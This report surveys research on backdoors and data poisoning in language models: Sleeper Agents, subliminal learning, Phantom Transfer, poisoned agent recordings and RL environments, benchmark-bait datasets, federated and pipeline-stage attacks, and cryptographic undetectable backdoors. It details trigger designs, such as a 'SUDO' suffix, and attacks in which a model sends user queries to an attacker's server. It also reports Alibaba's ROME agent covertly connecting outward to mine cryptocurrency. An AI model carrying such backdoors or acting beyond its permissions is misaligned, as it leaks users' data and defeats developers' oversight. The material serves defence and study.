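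The best-known study of persistent backdoors is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into Anthropic's Claude models. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the backdoors resisted SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train against them. Souly and colleagues note that persistence was greatest in larger models and in those trained to reason in hidden text before answering. But Hubinger's team inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, and Zhang and colleagues question whether this represents what an outside attacker could do.

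### Why the results differ

The table compares what happened to backdoors when all later training was clean.

| Experiment | Poison | Later clean training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanderson and colleagues | 90 SFT examples; obey harmful requests | DPO or PPO | Almost completely removed |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.1% of pretraining tokens; obey harmful requests | SFT and DPO | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
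| Zhang and colleagues | 0.1% of pretraining tokens; produce gibberish | SFT and DPO | Survived, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.1% of pretraining tokens; run a malicious command | SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | Survived, in 50.9% of attempts by the largest model |
| *Sleeper Agents* | Large malicious dataset in fine-tuning | SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training | Survived, especially in larger models |

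The most plausible explanation is that later training removes a backdoor when it teaches the opposite behaviour. Safety data contains many harmful requests paired with refusals, and a model that learns to refuse them may well keep refusing when someone adds a trigger sentence. This would explain both failures in the table. Ordinary safety data contains much less about file paths or gibberish, so it is probably less likely to remove backdoors that involve them. *Sleeper Agents* fits this explanation less well, because adversarial training targets bad behaviour directly but did not remove the backdoors.

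Later data can sometimes erase a backdoor without contradicting it. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the beginning of fine-tuning and followed them with harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these, the attack success rate had fallen almost to zero. The amounts of later training and poison evidently both matter, and the amount of poison ranged from 90 short examples to half a million documents.

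The way an attacker words the poison can also greatly affect whether the attack succeeds. Hu and colleagues compared imitation chats, in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the malicious command, with ordinary-looking documents stating that the command belongs with the trigger. With the file-path trigger and the largest model, the attack succeeded on 3.2% of prompts over 32 attempts when the poison was chats, and on 92.7% when it was documents. The researchers suggest that later chat training overwrites a learned response more easily than a learned belief. They did not test this explanation directly, but they kept the model and the later training constant, which makes their comparison better evidence than any comparison between papers.

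Larger model size helped the backdoor survive in their experiments and in *Sleeper Agents*. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the 8-billion-parameter models of Sanderson and colleagues lost their backdoors while a 4-billion-parameter agent kept one. Nobody has yet varied the behaviour, the amount of poisoned data, the wording and the model size together in one training pipeline. Developers of much larger models can't assume from these experiments that their own training on clean data will remove a backdoor.

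### The DeepSeek R1 claim

In February 2025, the AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN published *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025). It described what 0DIN called a real-world case of data poisoning, an attack on the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model. Pliny is a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get chatbots to break their own rules, and had published jailbreaks for more than 25 models on the code-sharing site GitHub. When a user asked R1 to research what Pliny says about "liberating" AI models and then liberate itself, it reportedly dropped its restrictions, even without internet access.

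Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the repository and that the text there had taught the model to ignore its safety rules. They did not examine the training data or give a success rate. They also did not report trying the same prompt with an invented hacker's name or on a model trained before the repository existed.

R1's training data may well have included Pliny's jailbreaks, since they were public and widely discussed, but a model can be trained on jailbreaks without acquiring a backdoor. The prompt was an open request to break the model's rules, and a model with weak safeguards might have complied whatever name was in it. To show that the repository caused the behaviour, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the repository and one without, or at least show that Pliny's name worked far better than other names.

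In a similar case from the same period, The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reported that Pliny had jailbroken Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. Some observers attributed this to poisoned training data too, but Pliny said the model's search tool had found instructions he had put on the internet months earlier. In that case, the text reached the model while it was answering, not during training. The same explanation could apply to the R1 case unless that model was offline, which the post states without offering evidence.

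The claim has since spread as fact. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, write that Pliny "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1" and cite the case as evidence that such attacks are already happening. Their only source is the 0DIN post. The case is better described as an unconfirmed report that a jailbreak worked, possibly helped by text in the training data.

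## Data written by models, and datasets and task environments supplied by others

A vendor that wants a hundred more answers about ibuprofen can pay its pharmacist to write them, or have a chatbot produce them in minutes. Some annotators use chatbots without permission, as they did in Scale AI's programme for Google. Developers also collect model-written data themselves, especially to train agents, which are models that act through software such as a web browser. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers increasingly replace costly human demonstrations with recordings of a strong "teacher" model at work, then train a cheaper "student" model to imitate the recordings.

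Models often grade such data too. In a pipeline that Boisvert and colleagues reproduced, hundreds of agents running on one Llama model explored websites. The same model then wrote a goal to fit what each agent had done and scored how well the actions matched it. Only runs with high scores became training data. Because one model produced, labelled and graded the data, a weakness in that model could affect all three steps.

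The developer therefore has to trust the model that generated the data, whoever trained that model, and whoever wrote its instructions. A vendor may deliver 10,000 answers without identifying any of the three.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a preference through unrelated data, an effect they named subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) summarise the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Cloud's team instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Bad traits can spread the same way. In the news story *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, Hughes (2026) reported that models picked up violent tendencies from data that didn't mention violence.

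In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with several animals. For wolves, they instructed a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to love wolves and continue lists of three-digit numbers. They deleted every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, kept 10,000 of the rest, and trained the original model on them without the instruction to love wolves. They then asked the newly trained model 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each. Both the training and the questions used Qwen's usual system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. At the training setting that worked best with this prompt, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

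Blank and colleagues explain the effect through the model's internal activity, which a computer stores as a long list of numbers, or vector. Let h(s, x) be this activity when the model receives instruction s and prompt x. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activity by an average of

v_teacher = average of [h_original(s_trait, x) − h_original(s_neutral, x)]

and training shifts the student's activity by an average of

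v_student = average of [h_student(s_neutral, x) − h_original(s_neutral, x)]

The teacher's and student's shifts point in similar directions. The teacher's shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. The student can predict those numbers better by acquiring a similar shift, which also changes the student's answers about animals. When the researchers removed v_teacher while the teacher was writing, students trained on the resulting numbers picked up almost none of the preference. Undoing the change along v_student in a trained student removed more than half of the effect.

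This also explains why subliminal learning works mostly when teacher and student start from the same base model. Different models represent "wolf" with different directions, so a shift that helps one model predict the numbers may not help another. Blank and colleagues found that adding a trait's vector to OLMo, a model from a different family than Qwen, made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

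The condition protects a developer whose vendor uses an unrelated model, but not a developer who trains a new model on answers from an earlier model with the same base, or who fine-tunes a public model that the vendor also uses to write data.

Even with a shared base model, the effect is fragile. The open-model experiments relied on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and trains a small addition:

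W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B and A are narrow matrices, r is their width, and α sets the strength of the addition. With Qwen's usual system prompt, the wolf preference peaked at r = 32 and had almost disappeared at r = 512. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw it only with LoRA. Cloud's team found strong effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models.

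The system prompt also affected how often the student mentioned wolves. When Nief and colleagues trained and tested a student with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, up to 98% of its answers mentioned them. When they trained a student with Qwen's usual prompt but tested it with none, only about 13% did. A developer who tests a model without the system prompt used in deployment could therefore miss such a trait.

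The attack also takes a lot of data. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), most demonstrations use tens of thousands of examples, so an annotator who slips a few dozen chatbot answers into a project is unlikely to transmit much this way.

A related method needs no teacher. In the preliminary note *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) started with lists of truly random numbers, calculated how training on each number would affect a model's stated favourite animal, and then left some numbers out of training to shift the answer towards, for example, elephants. The best numbers to leave out differed between models, and even between training runs with the same recipe, so an outside supplier would find this method hard to exploit.

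### Phantom Transfer

An attacker who relies on subliminal learning has to know the customer's base model. When Cloud's team trained Qwen on data from GPT-4o, the effect almost vanished. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by using ordinary questions and answers instead of numbers.

The researchers had a teacher model answer questions from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 examples. A hidden instruction told the teacher to write with a positive feeling towards Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, while the visible prompt asked for brief answers. The researchers then removed any answer that matched one of about 100 word patterns related to the target. They also briefed GPT-5.1-mini on the attack, had it check each answer three times, and discarded any answer in which it detected the sentiment even once. The remaining answers looked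 like ordinary short answers, such as one that described an API as "A software intermediary."

The table gives results for GPT-4.1 students trained on answers from a Gemma 3 teacher. The success rate is how often the student named the target in reply to 50 questions about its favourite person, country and so on. For the unfiltered column, the researchers removed a random tenth of the dataset as a control.

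| Target | Poisoned answers that the briefed filter caught | Success rate, unfiltered | Success rate after the briefed filter | Success rate after another model reworded every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 1.4% | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 2.3% | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 2.8% | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The low detection rates are less surprising given that the researchers had already used the same model to discard whatever it could recognise. A real attacker could do that too. The stronger finding is that the remaining text still carried the preference. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences, and none stopped the attack consistently. They call the reductions from their strongest defences marginal, but rewording lowered the average success rate over the four targets from 57% to 39% in GPT-4.1, and from 60% to 33% in the smaller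 GPT-4.1 Mini.

The attack worked across model families, but unevenly. The pro-Reagan data from Gemma 3 worked on 96% of questions when the student was Qwen3 but only 6% when it was Gemma 4, which is more closely related to the teacher. The researchers suspect that models learn common associations between a subject and ways of writing during pretraining. One of the few answers the filter caught in the pro-UK data listed "bin liners" among forgotten party supplies, where an American would write "trash bags". Fainter cues may remain in the answers that passed the filter.

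Draganov and colleagues poisoned the whole dataset in most of these experiments, but the effect depended on the fraction of the data that was poisoned. Two thousand poisoned answers in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. Mixing in another supplier's clean data should therefore weaken the attack. By contrast, Souly and colleagues needed about 250 documents to create a gibberish backdoor, whatever the size of the dataset. Draganov and colleagues also tested only short answers and did not follow the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

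The experiments were run to study secret loyalties, which are trained tendencies to covertly advance one party's interests. A model that names Reagan as its favourite president has a planted preference, but the experiments do not show that it would act on Reagan's behalf. In a second version, which came closer to a usable backdoor, models trained on 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples favoured Catholicism more often when the prompt mentioned Reagan.

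### Inductive backdoors

A dataset can also create a backdoor by leading the model to a generalisation that no single example contains. Researchers call this an inductive backdoor. In its purest form, neither the trigger nor the behaviour appears in the data, so searching the examples will not reveal either one.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) describe a milder case in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. Jan Betley and colleagues had built a dataset about food that paired dates in 2027 with Israeli dishes and dates from 2024 to 2026 with dishes from other countries. The data contained the trigger, a date in 2027, but the resulting behaviour extended well beyond food. Given a date in May 2027 and asked to name the world's best intelligence agency, the trained model favoured Israel's Mossad.

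Mahmoud and colleagues reproduced this in a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights. They had identified internal features that many ordinary backdoors share, but these hardly responded to the 2027 backdoor. The two features that controlled it concerned Hebrew text and Israel. The model had apparently learned an association with one country rather than a general switch into a different mode of behaviour.

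Draganov and colleagues ran their filters on the same food data. A filter that counted unusual words caught none of it, but a language model given a full description of the attack caught all of it with no false alarms. So such a dataset is easier to filter than Phantom Transfer for someone who knows the pattern. A reviewer without that description would see dates and dishes and have to guess that the pairing matters. These tests covered one milder example, so they reveal little about how well a filter would work when the trigger is missing too.

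### Datasets that raise benchmark scores

An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset still needs someone to train on it. Developers often choose data that raises a model's score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* describes how an attacker could exploit this with a dataset made up mostly of clean examples that teach the tested skill, plus a small part that plants a backdoor.

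One experiment used FalseReject, a benchmark that checks whether models answer harmless questions that sound dangerous. The researchers poisoned 2% of the training data to make the model refuse requests about certain subjects, such as preventing self-harm. After training, the score of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on the clean benchmark rose from 53% to 90%, but the model also refused 92% of new requests on the chosen subjects, which the benchmark score did not reveal.

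The experiments covered three benchmarks, two models and five ways for the poison to reach the training data. The benchmark score rose in all 30 combinations, and the attack succeeded on 82 to 100% of new prompts containing the trigger. In some combinations, the attacker poisoned the benchmark's own test questions, which developers may train on directly, or after a model has rewritten them, to inflate their scores.

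When three commercial models reworded the poisoned questions, the rare words that served as one trigger disappeared in every case. A trigger based on the topic of AI survived in more than 99% of questions, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the topic. Having a model rewrite purchased data is therefore a reasonable defence against triggers made of unusual strings, but a poor one against triggers that depend on meaning.

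In another arrangement, the attacker controlled both the training data and the test, and put the same hidden cue to the right answer in both. Scores on two of the benchmarks rose above 99%. Some vendors, like Surge AI, sell training data and also publish tests, so a vendor could easily be in this position. Measuring improvement on a test from a source other than the vendor would remove the advantage.

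These experiments do not show that developers would choose the poisoned data. On two of the three benchmarks, the baseline was a model with no extra training, so a clean dataset might have raised the score just as much. The models were also small, with 3 to 4 billion weights, and the researchers ran each combination once.

### What the supplier of a task environment controls

A developer can inspect a dataset before training, but a task environment responds to the model during training. Each part of an environment like the mock pharmacy described earlier gives its supplier a different way to interfere.

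| Part | In the mock pharmacy | What a dishonest supplier could do |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The prescription and the patient's file | Hide instructions to the agent in the file, or include a trigger in chosen tasks |
| Tools | The stock system and a messaging program | Return false results, or results that contain instructions |
| Network access | A connection for looking up medicine leaflets | Leave open a route to its own server, which could record the tasks and send back answers |
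| Grader | A program that checks the drug, the dose and the pharmacist's dozen criteria | Award points for an unwanted action, or ignore it as long as the task succeeds |

Corrupting the grader would be the most direct attack, because the model learns whatever the grader rewards. Reward models are graders too, and poisoning them has this effect. The experiments below tampered with other parts and left the grader intact.

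### Poisoned recordings of agents

Boisvert and colleagues first tested the simplest attack, in which a vendor sells recordings of agents at work and includes some poisoned recordings. In the poisoned recordings, the agent meets a trigger, sends the user's private information to an outside server, and then finishes its task. In a test using a simulated shop, adding 40 poisoned recordings to 4,000 clean ones had no effect. Adding 80 gave an attack success rate of 1%, and adding 100 gave 97%. The agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data, so checking task performance would not have exposed the backdoor.

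The attacker can also poison recordings without supplying any. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in a tool's output or on a web page, where a teacher agent would read them while the developer was recording it. The teacher sometimes followed them, and its bad action became a training example for the student. In the web version, a poisoned recording also had to be accepted by the Llama model that wrote the goals and graded the results. The poisoned recordings it accepted made up 2.3% of the data.

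After training, the student obeyed the same instructions in 100% of shop tasks and 92% of web tasks, up from 17% and 41% before. Training thus made an existing weakness much worse. The attacker must still get the finished agent to read the instructions, but anyone who controls a page that both agents visit can do this without supplying anything to the developer.

The best of four safety filters caught 69% of the poisoned web recordings without flagging any clean ones, leaving fewer than 400 poisoned recordings. The direct attack on web agents needed at least 225 poisoned recordings to have any effect, and 454 were enough for 99% success. The number left after filtering falls between these two, so it is unclear how well the attack would have worked.

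Reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor either. The researchers trained a poisoned shop agent further on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it only for completing them. Its task success rose from 35% to 45%, but the attack still worked more than 99% of the time. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, so the training never penalized the backdoored behavior.

### When honest rewards strengthen a backdoor

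Reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor if the hidden behaviour is rewarded. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned some of the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data to teach a model to send the user's question to an attacker's server and use the reply. After SFT, the model did this in at most 0.2% of attempts, too rarely to be noticed in a casual check. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on clean tasks with a clean grader.

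The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model attempt each task several times and compares the scores. In simplified form, an attempt's advantage is

A = its score − the average score of the group

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose the model answers a certain kind of question correctly 30% of the time, while the attacker's server always knows the answer. In a group of eight attempts, one asks the server and scores 1, and the other seven score 0.3 on average. The group average is 0.39, so the attempt that used the server has an advantage of 0.61 and the others average −0.09. At a rate of 0.1%, ten thousand attempts contain about ten such calls, and each success makes the next one more likely.

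The researchers tested Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Qwen made no calls to the server in the first 144 training steps, but by step 300 it was making them in nearly every attempt. Claude reached about 98% of attempts. On kinds of questions that were not in the training data, Qwen called the server in about 20% of attempts and Claude in about 13%. Accuracy on these questions also rose, so a developer who looked only at scores would have seen an improvement.

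Each call gives the attacker a copy of the question, exposing the developer's tasks during training and its users' messages after release. The server can also influence the model through its replies. In one test, the replies included a request for Qwen to copy a recommendation for a 3D printer brand into its answers. Mentions of that brand rose from 7% to 68% on 103 new questions about printers, even when the model did not contact the server. Claude refused to copy the advertisement, but its safety training did not stop it from sending questions to the server in the other experiments.

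The attack has several preconditions. Enough of the SFT data must be poisoned, and Qwen did not develop the habit when only 2% was. The SFT data must also overlap with the later tasks, and the server must have the answers, which is easier if the developer trains on public questions. Above all, the environment must let the model connect to an unknown server. Lai and colleagues point out that environments for agents routinely allow outside connections and that developers seldom monitor how models use them. They cite Alibaba's ROME agent, which opened a hidden connection to an outside machine during training and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba's training monitors missed it, and the first alerts came from a cloud firewall.

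## Training a model jointly or having someone else train it

The suppliers described so far deliver data or tasks to a developer, who trains the model. Some organisations instead train a model together or pay another company to train it. Suppose ten hospitals want a model that answers questions about medicines, and each has patient records that the others lack.

Several hospitals could train a shared model by pooling their records in one place. They could instead use federated learning, in which each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a coordinator only the resulting change in the weights, called an update. The coordinator combines the updates and sends out the new model for the next round. The hospitals could also hire a company to do the training.

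| Arrangement | Who sees the records | Who sees the weights | What a dishonest party can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | Whoever runs the training | Whoever runs the training, and usually every hospital at the end | A hospital can change its own records |
| Federated learning | Each hospital sees only its own | Every hospital, in every round; the coordinator also sees the separate updates | A hospital can change its own update; the coordinator can change the shared model |
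| Outsourced training | The company | The company throughout, the hospitals at the end | The company can change the data, the training program and the weights |

Federated learning protects confidentiality but somewhat weakens integrity. The coordinator never sees the records behind an update, so it cannot check that they are genuine or that the hospital used any records at all.

### Poisoning pooled data

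Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, asked how much harm some of the partners can do whatever learning method the group uses. Let m be the number of parties, k the number that the attacker controls, and p the fraction of each controlled party's data that the attacker may alter. Let μ be the probability that the finished model has some bad property when nobody attacks, such as giving the wrong maximum dose of a particular drug. They proved that some attack always raises this probability to about

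μ^(1 − pk/m)

or more. With ten hospitals, μ = 0.05 and p = 0.5, an attacker who controls two hospitals can raise the probability from 0.05 to about 0.07. Five hospitals give 0.11, and all ten give 0.22.

The attack needs no false labels. Whenever a controlled hospital is about to send a record that the attacker may alter, the attacker draws a realistic record, fills in the rest of the dataset at random and simulates the training. If the simulated model is bad, the attacker submits the record. Otherwise, the attacker draws another and repeats the test. Doing this for every record in the dataset would make each sequence of records that leads to a bad model 1/μ times as likely as before, so a bad model would be certain. Doing it for a share q = pk/m of the records multiplies the probability of these sequences by at least (1/μ)^q on average, which raises the probability of a bad model from μ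 to at least μ^(1 − q).

The proof assumes that the attacker picks the hospitals before training starts and can draw realistic samples of every hospital's data, but not see the honest hospitals' actual records in advance. The formula gives an average over all possible choices of k hospitals, so at least one pair will reach 0.07, but a particular pair may not.

Nobody could run this attack on a large language model, because each draw requires a complete simulated training run, and with μ = 0.05 the attacker would need about 20 runs to choose the first record. The theorem matters more as a limit on defences, because it shows that if a bad outcome can happen by chance, no way of filtering or combining the data can stop partners from making it more likely.

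The theorem also guarantees much less than practical attacks achieve. An ordinary model almost never produces gibberish after one particular trigger, so μ is close to zero and the formula guarantees the attacker almost nothing. Yet Souly and colleagues created that behaviour with 250 documents, because they designed their poison for a particular kind of model and did not have to keep it realistic.

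### How one update can outweigh the rest

In the simplest form of federated learning, the coordinator adds the average of the R updates to the current weights:

new weights = old weights + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_R) / R

Suppose five hospitals take part, and the four honest ones send changes of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4 for one weight. The fifth wants the average change to be −1. The honest changes add up to 4.2, so it sends 5 × (−1) − 4.2 = −9.2. It can do the same for every other weight if it can estimate what the others will send.

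A coordinator can instead take the median of the five values for each weight, or use Krum, a rule that Peva Blanchard and colleagues published in 2017. For each update, Krum adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of updates and f is the number of attackers to guard against. With five hospitals and one attacker, it uses the two nearest neighbours. Krum then adopts the single update with the lowest total.

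| Honest updates | Attacker's update | Average | Median | Krum's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 | −9.2 | −1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| −4, 0, 3, 6 | −2 | 0.6 | 0 | −2 |

The median and Krum both work in the top row, where the honest hospitals have similar patients and send similar updates. In the bottom row, the hospitals' patients differ, perhaps because one hospital treats children and another treats cancer. Their updates differ too, so an attacker can send a false value that doesn't stand out. Krum selects the attacker's −2 because it is close to two other updates, although the honest average is 1.25.

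These rules can also discard honest updates that differ from the majority's. If four hospitals send 0 and the children's hospital sends 5, the median is 0, and the model learns nothing from the children's records.

In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) saw a similar problem with language models. They simulated 16 participants with no coordinator. Each one fine-tuned a model on its own data with LoRA, sent the result to its neighbours and averaged what it received with its own. A single attacker trained its copy to refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic".

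In one setting, with a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, the backdoor had little effect for the first twelve rounds and then spread quickly. By the last round, the worst-affected honest participant's model refused up to 78% of requests containing the trigger, compared with 5% when nobody attacked, even though that participant had never trained on a poisoned example.

AlignIns, an existing detector that flags updates pointing in an unusual direction, failed because the participants' data differed. It rejected over a third of the honest updates and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's.

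Biswas and colleagues built CHORUS, which tests how a neighbour's model behaves. The recipient gives the model a few sample exchanges, one of which pairs an arbitrary word with a refusal, and then sends a new request containing that word. A model with a refusal backdoor copies the refusal more readily than a clean one. Everyone who received the same model compares results and votes on whether to reject it. Another test looks for a refusal sentence that the model has memorised. CHORUS caught every poisoned update and rejected at most 4.7% of those from honest participants.

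Both of CHORUS's tests check for refusals, so they would probably miss a backdoor that makes the model recommend one company's painkiller. CHORUS also requires most of each participant's neighbours to be honest.

### Large models trained by strangers

Hospitals that train a model together know who their partners are, but some projects let strangers join over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 processors could help pretrain. The model does about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

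A program called a validator selects which participants' updates to use. It measures how much each update improves the model's predictions on a small sample of text. It also compares the improvement on the text it assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text, and gives a negative score if the improvement on the other text is larger, because that suggests the participant copied someone else's work. The project averages only the selected updates, after scaling them relative to their median size. A simple version of this scaling would limit every value in the top row of the table to between −1.1 and 1.1, which would change the average from −1.0 to 0.56.

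These checks should work well against participants who are lazy or want to wreck the model. They are less likely to catch a backdoor, because a backdoored update can still improve predictions on ordinary text, and the validator's sample is unlikely to include the trigger.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, divided a model with 8.6 billion weights into seven consecutive stages, and each machine contributed by a participant held only one. Text entered at the first stage, and each machine passed its results to a machine at the next, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines took part, most of them with consumer graphics cards, and they could join or leave at any time.

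Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has the full weights, which would make the model hard for a contributor to steal. But Pluralis, the company behind the project, ran the service that saved copies of the model during training, so it could presumably have assembled the full model more easily than any contributor.

Controlling one stage of a model can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) split a Llama model with 1 billion weights into four stages and gave the attacker the second, where the attacker could see neither the input text nor the model's output.

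The attacker first trained a private copy of the same public model to help with harmful requests whenever the prompt ended in "SUDO", changing only the second of its four stages, and recorded how that stage's weights changed. The group then fine-tuned the shared model on conversations about finance. Every 25 steps, the attacker added a tenth of the recorded change to the shared model's second stage, until all of it had been added.

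The finished model replied safely to 80% of harmful requests without the trigger and to 6% with it. Its performance on the finance data barely declined. The backdoor still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests after further safety training, but the same training erased the backdoor when the attacker had added the whole change at once. The attacker has to know the base model and which layers the stage contains, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on much larger models.

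A median offers no protection when only one party holds each stage, because there is no other copy of that stage to compare. *SENTINEL* (2026) adds that defences designed for averaging fail in pipelines because a fault in one stage affects all the later ones. It proposes checking what passes between stages, and in tests with hundreds of machines these checks caught attacks meant to disrupt training. They have less to detect in an attack like that of Ersoy and colleagues, which barely affects ordinary performance.

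### Poisoned answers in shared reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning suits participants with slow connections because they can exchange written answers, which are tiny compared with a model's weights. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied groups that train this way with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. The participants answered maths or programming problems and shared their answers, then each trained its own model of 1.5 billion weights on all the answers. In most experiments, one of four participants was malicious.

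GRPO gives each answer a single advantage, and training strengthens or weakens every word of the answer accordingly. The grader checked only the format and the final result. The attacker could therefore submit a correct solution with something extra in it, and the honest models would learn the extra part too.

- When the attacker's solutions began with the phrase "Hail to the Thief", the honest models wrote it in almost every answer within about 40 rounds.
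- When the attacker's working included "2 + 2 = 5" but still reached the right final answer, the honest models made the same mistake about 90% of the time.
- When the attacker's programs loaded a software library that the attacker could own, over half of the honest models' programs loaded it too. The owner could make the library malicious after the model was in use.
- When the attacker chose correct but needlessly long answers, the honest models' answers more than doubled in length, which makes a model more expensive to run.

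An attacker who writes all the answers to a problem can make the poisoning more effective by deliberately getting some of them wrong. If 12 poisoned answers all score 1, the average is also 1, so every advantage is zero and the models learn nothing. If the attacker replaces six of them with gibberish that scores 0, the average drops to 0.5. The full GRPO formula also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which is 0.5, so each remaining poisoned answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1. Participants who each contribute a few answers to every problem are harder to attack, because no single participant controls a whole group.

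The detailed results for Blagoev and colleagues' two defences are less favourable than they claim in their abstract, where they write that the defences prevent everything except the long answers. One defence runs each answer through the shared model and rejects it if any word was not among the model's 50 most likely choices at that point. This stopped the planted phrase and the library but not the false sum, because "5" is a fairly likely continuation of "2 + 2 =". The defence also works only if everyone has the same model.

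The other defence uses a separate model with 14 billion weights to judge each answer. It blocked the phrase and the library completely. The false sum spread until about round 50, after which the honest models unlearned it. But the judge accepted only 75% of good solutions taken from the maths dataset. A judge with 32 billion weights accepted 96% of them, but it also let through 37% of the answers containing the planted phrase.

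Sanderson and colleagues describe GRPO as essentially robust to poisoned preference data, because it can use an automatic grader instead of outside labels. But they assume a trusted provider of computing power and exclude groups that train a model jointly. When strangers write the answers used in training, an attacker can use those answers to compromise the model.

### Backdoors that a hired trainer can hide

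Much of the research on backdoors began with outsourced training. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) pointed out that training a network could take weeks on many processors, so users were sending the job to cloud companies. A dishonest company could return a network that did very well on the client's tests but misbehaved on inputs the company chose. They demonstrated this with networks that read handwritten digits and American road signs.

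Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that it can be practically impossible for a client to find such a backdoor by examining the network. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount. It could then sell this service to applicants.

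One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The company adds a hidden check that reads certain small details of the application as a signature and overrides the normal decision if the signature is valid. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a bank that can only submit applications and see the decisions will not find an application on which the backdoored classifier differs from the honest one. Even someone who has seen several doctored applications cannot make a new one. This guarantee doesn't cover a bank that can read the classifier's code and weights, where the signature check might be visible.

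The other constructions remain hidden even from a bank with the weights and the training data, but they apply only to certain simple models. One such model is trained with the random Fourier features method, which turns an input into many wave-like features with randomly chosen directions and trains only the final step that combines them. The dishonest company follows this method, except that it draws the directions from a specially designed distribution. The directions look random, but adding one secret vector to an input reverses nearly all the features, which flips the decision.

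Telling these directions from truly random ones would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve those lattice problems. A similar construction for neural networks with a single hidden layer of random weights relies on the assumption that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of points in a random graph that are all connected to one another. If either assumption is false, the corresponding proof fails.

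These stronger proofs do not cover language models, whose many layers all change during training. They do show that untampered data and an untampered training program are not enough if the trainer controls the random numbers. The bank could supply the random numbers itself, but it would then need proof that the company had used them.

Goldwasser and colleagues also considered removing a backdoor without finding it. Further training may not help, because they could make the signature backdoor survive it. Adding random noise to every application before classifying it can work if the noise is larger than the company's secret changes. But a company that knows about the noise can make bigger changes, and the noise needed to counter them may ruin the classifier.

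A supplier who can only label data cannot hide a backdoor this well. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this. If training on a supplier's labelled examples teaches a model to recognise triggers, anyone with an equally large set of such examples can run the same training and recover the trigger rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the supplier's own attack fails. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, both the attacker and the defender did no better than chance when the trigger rule was cryptographically hard.

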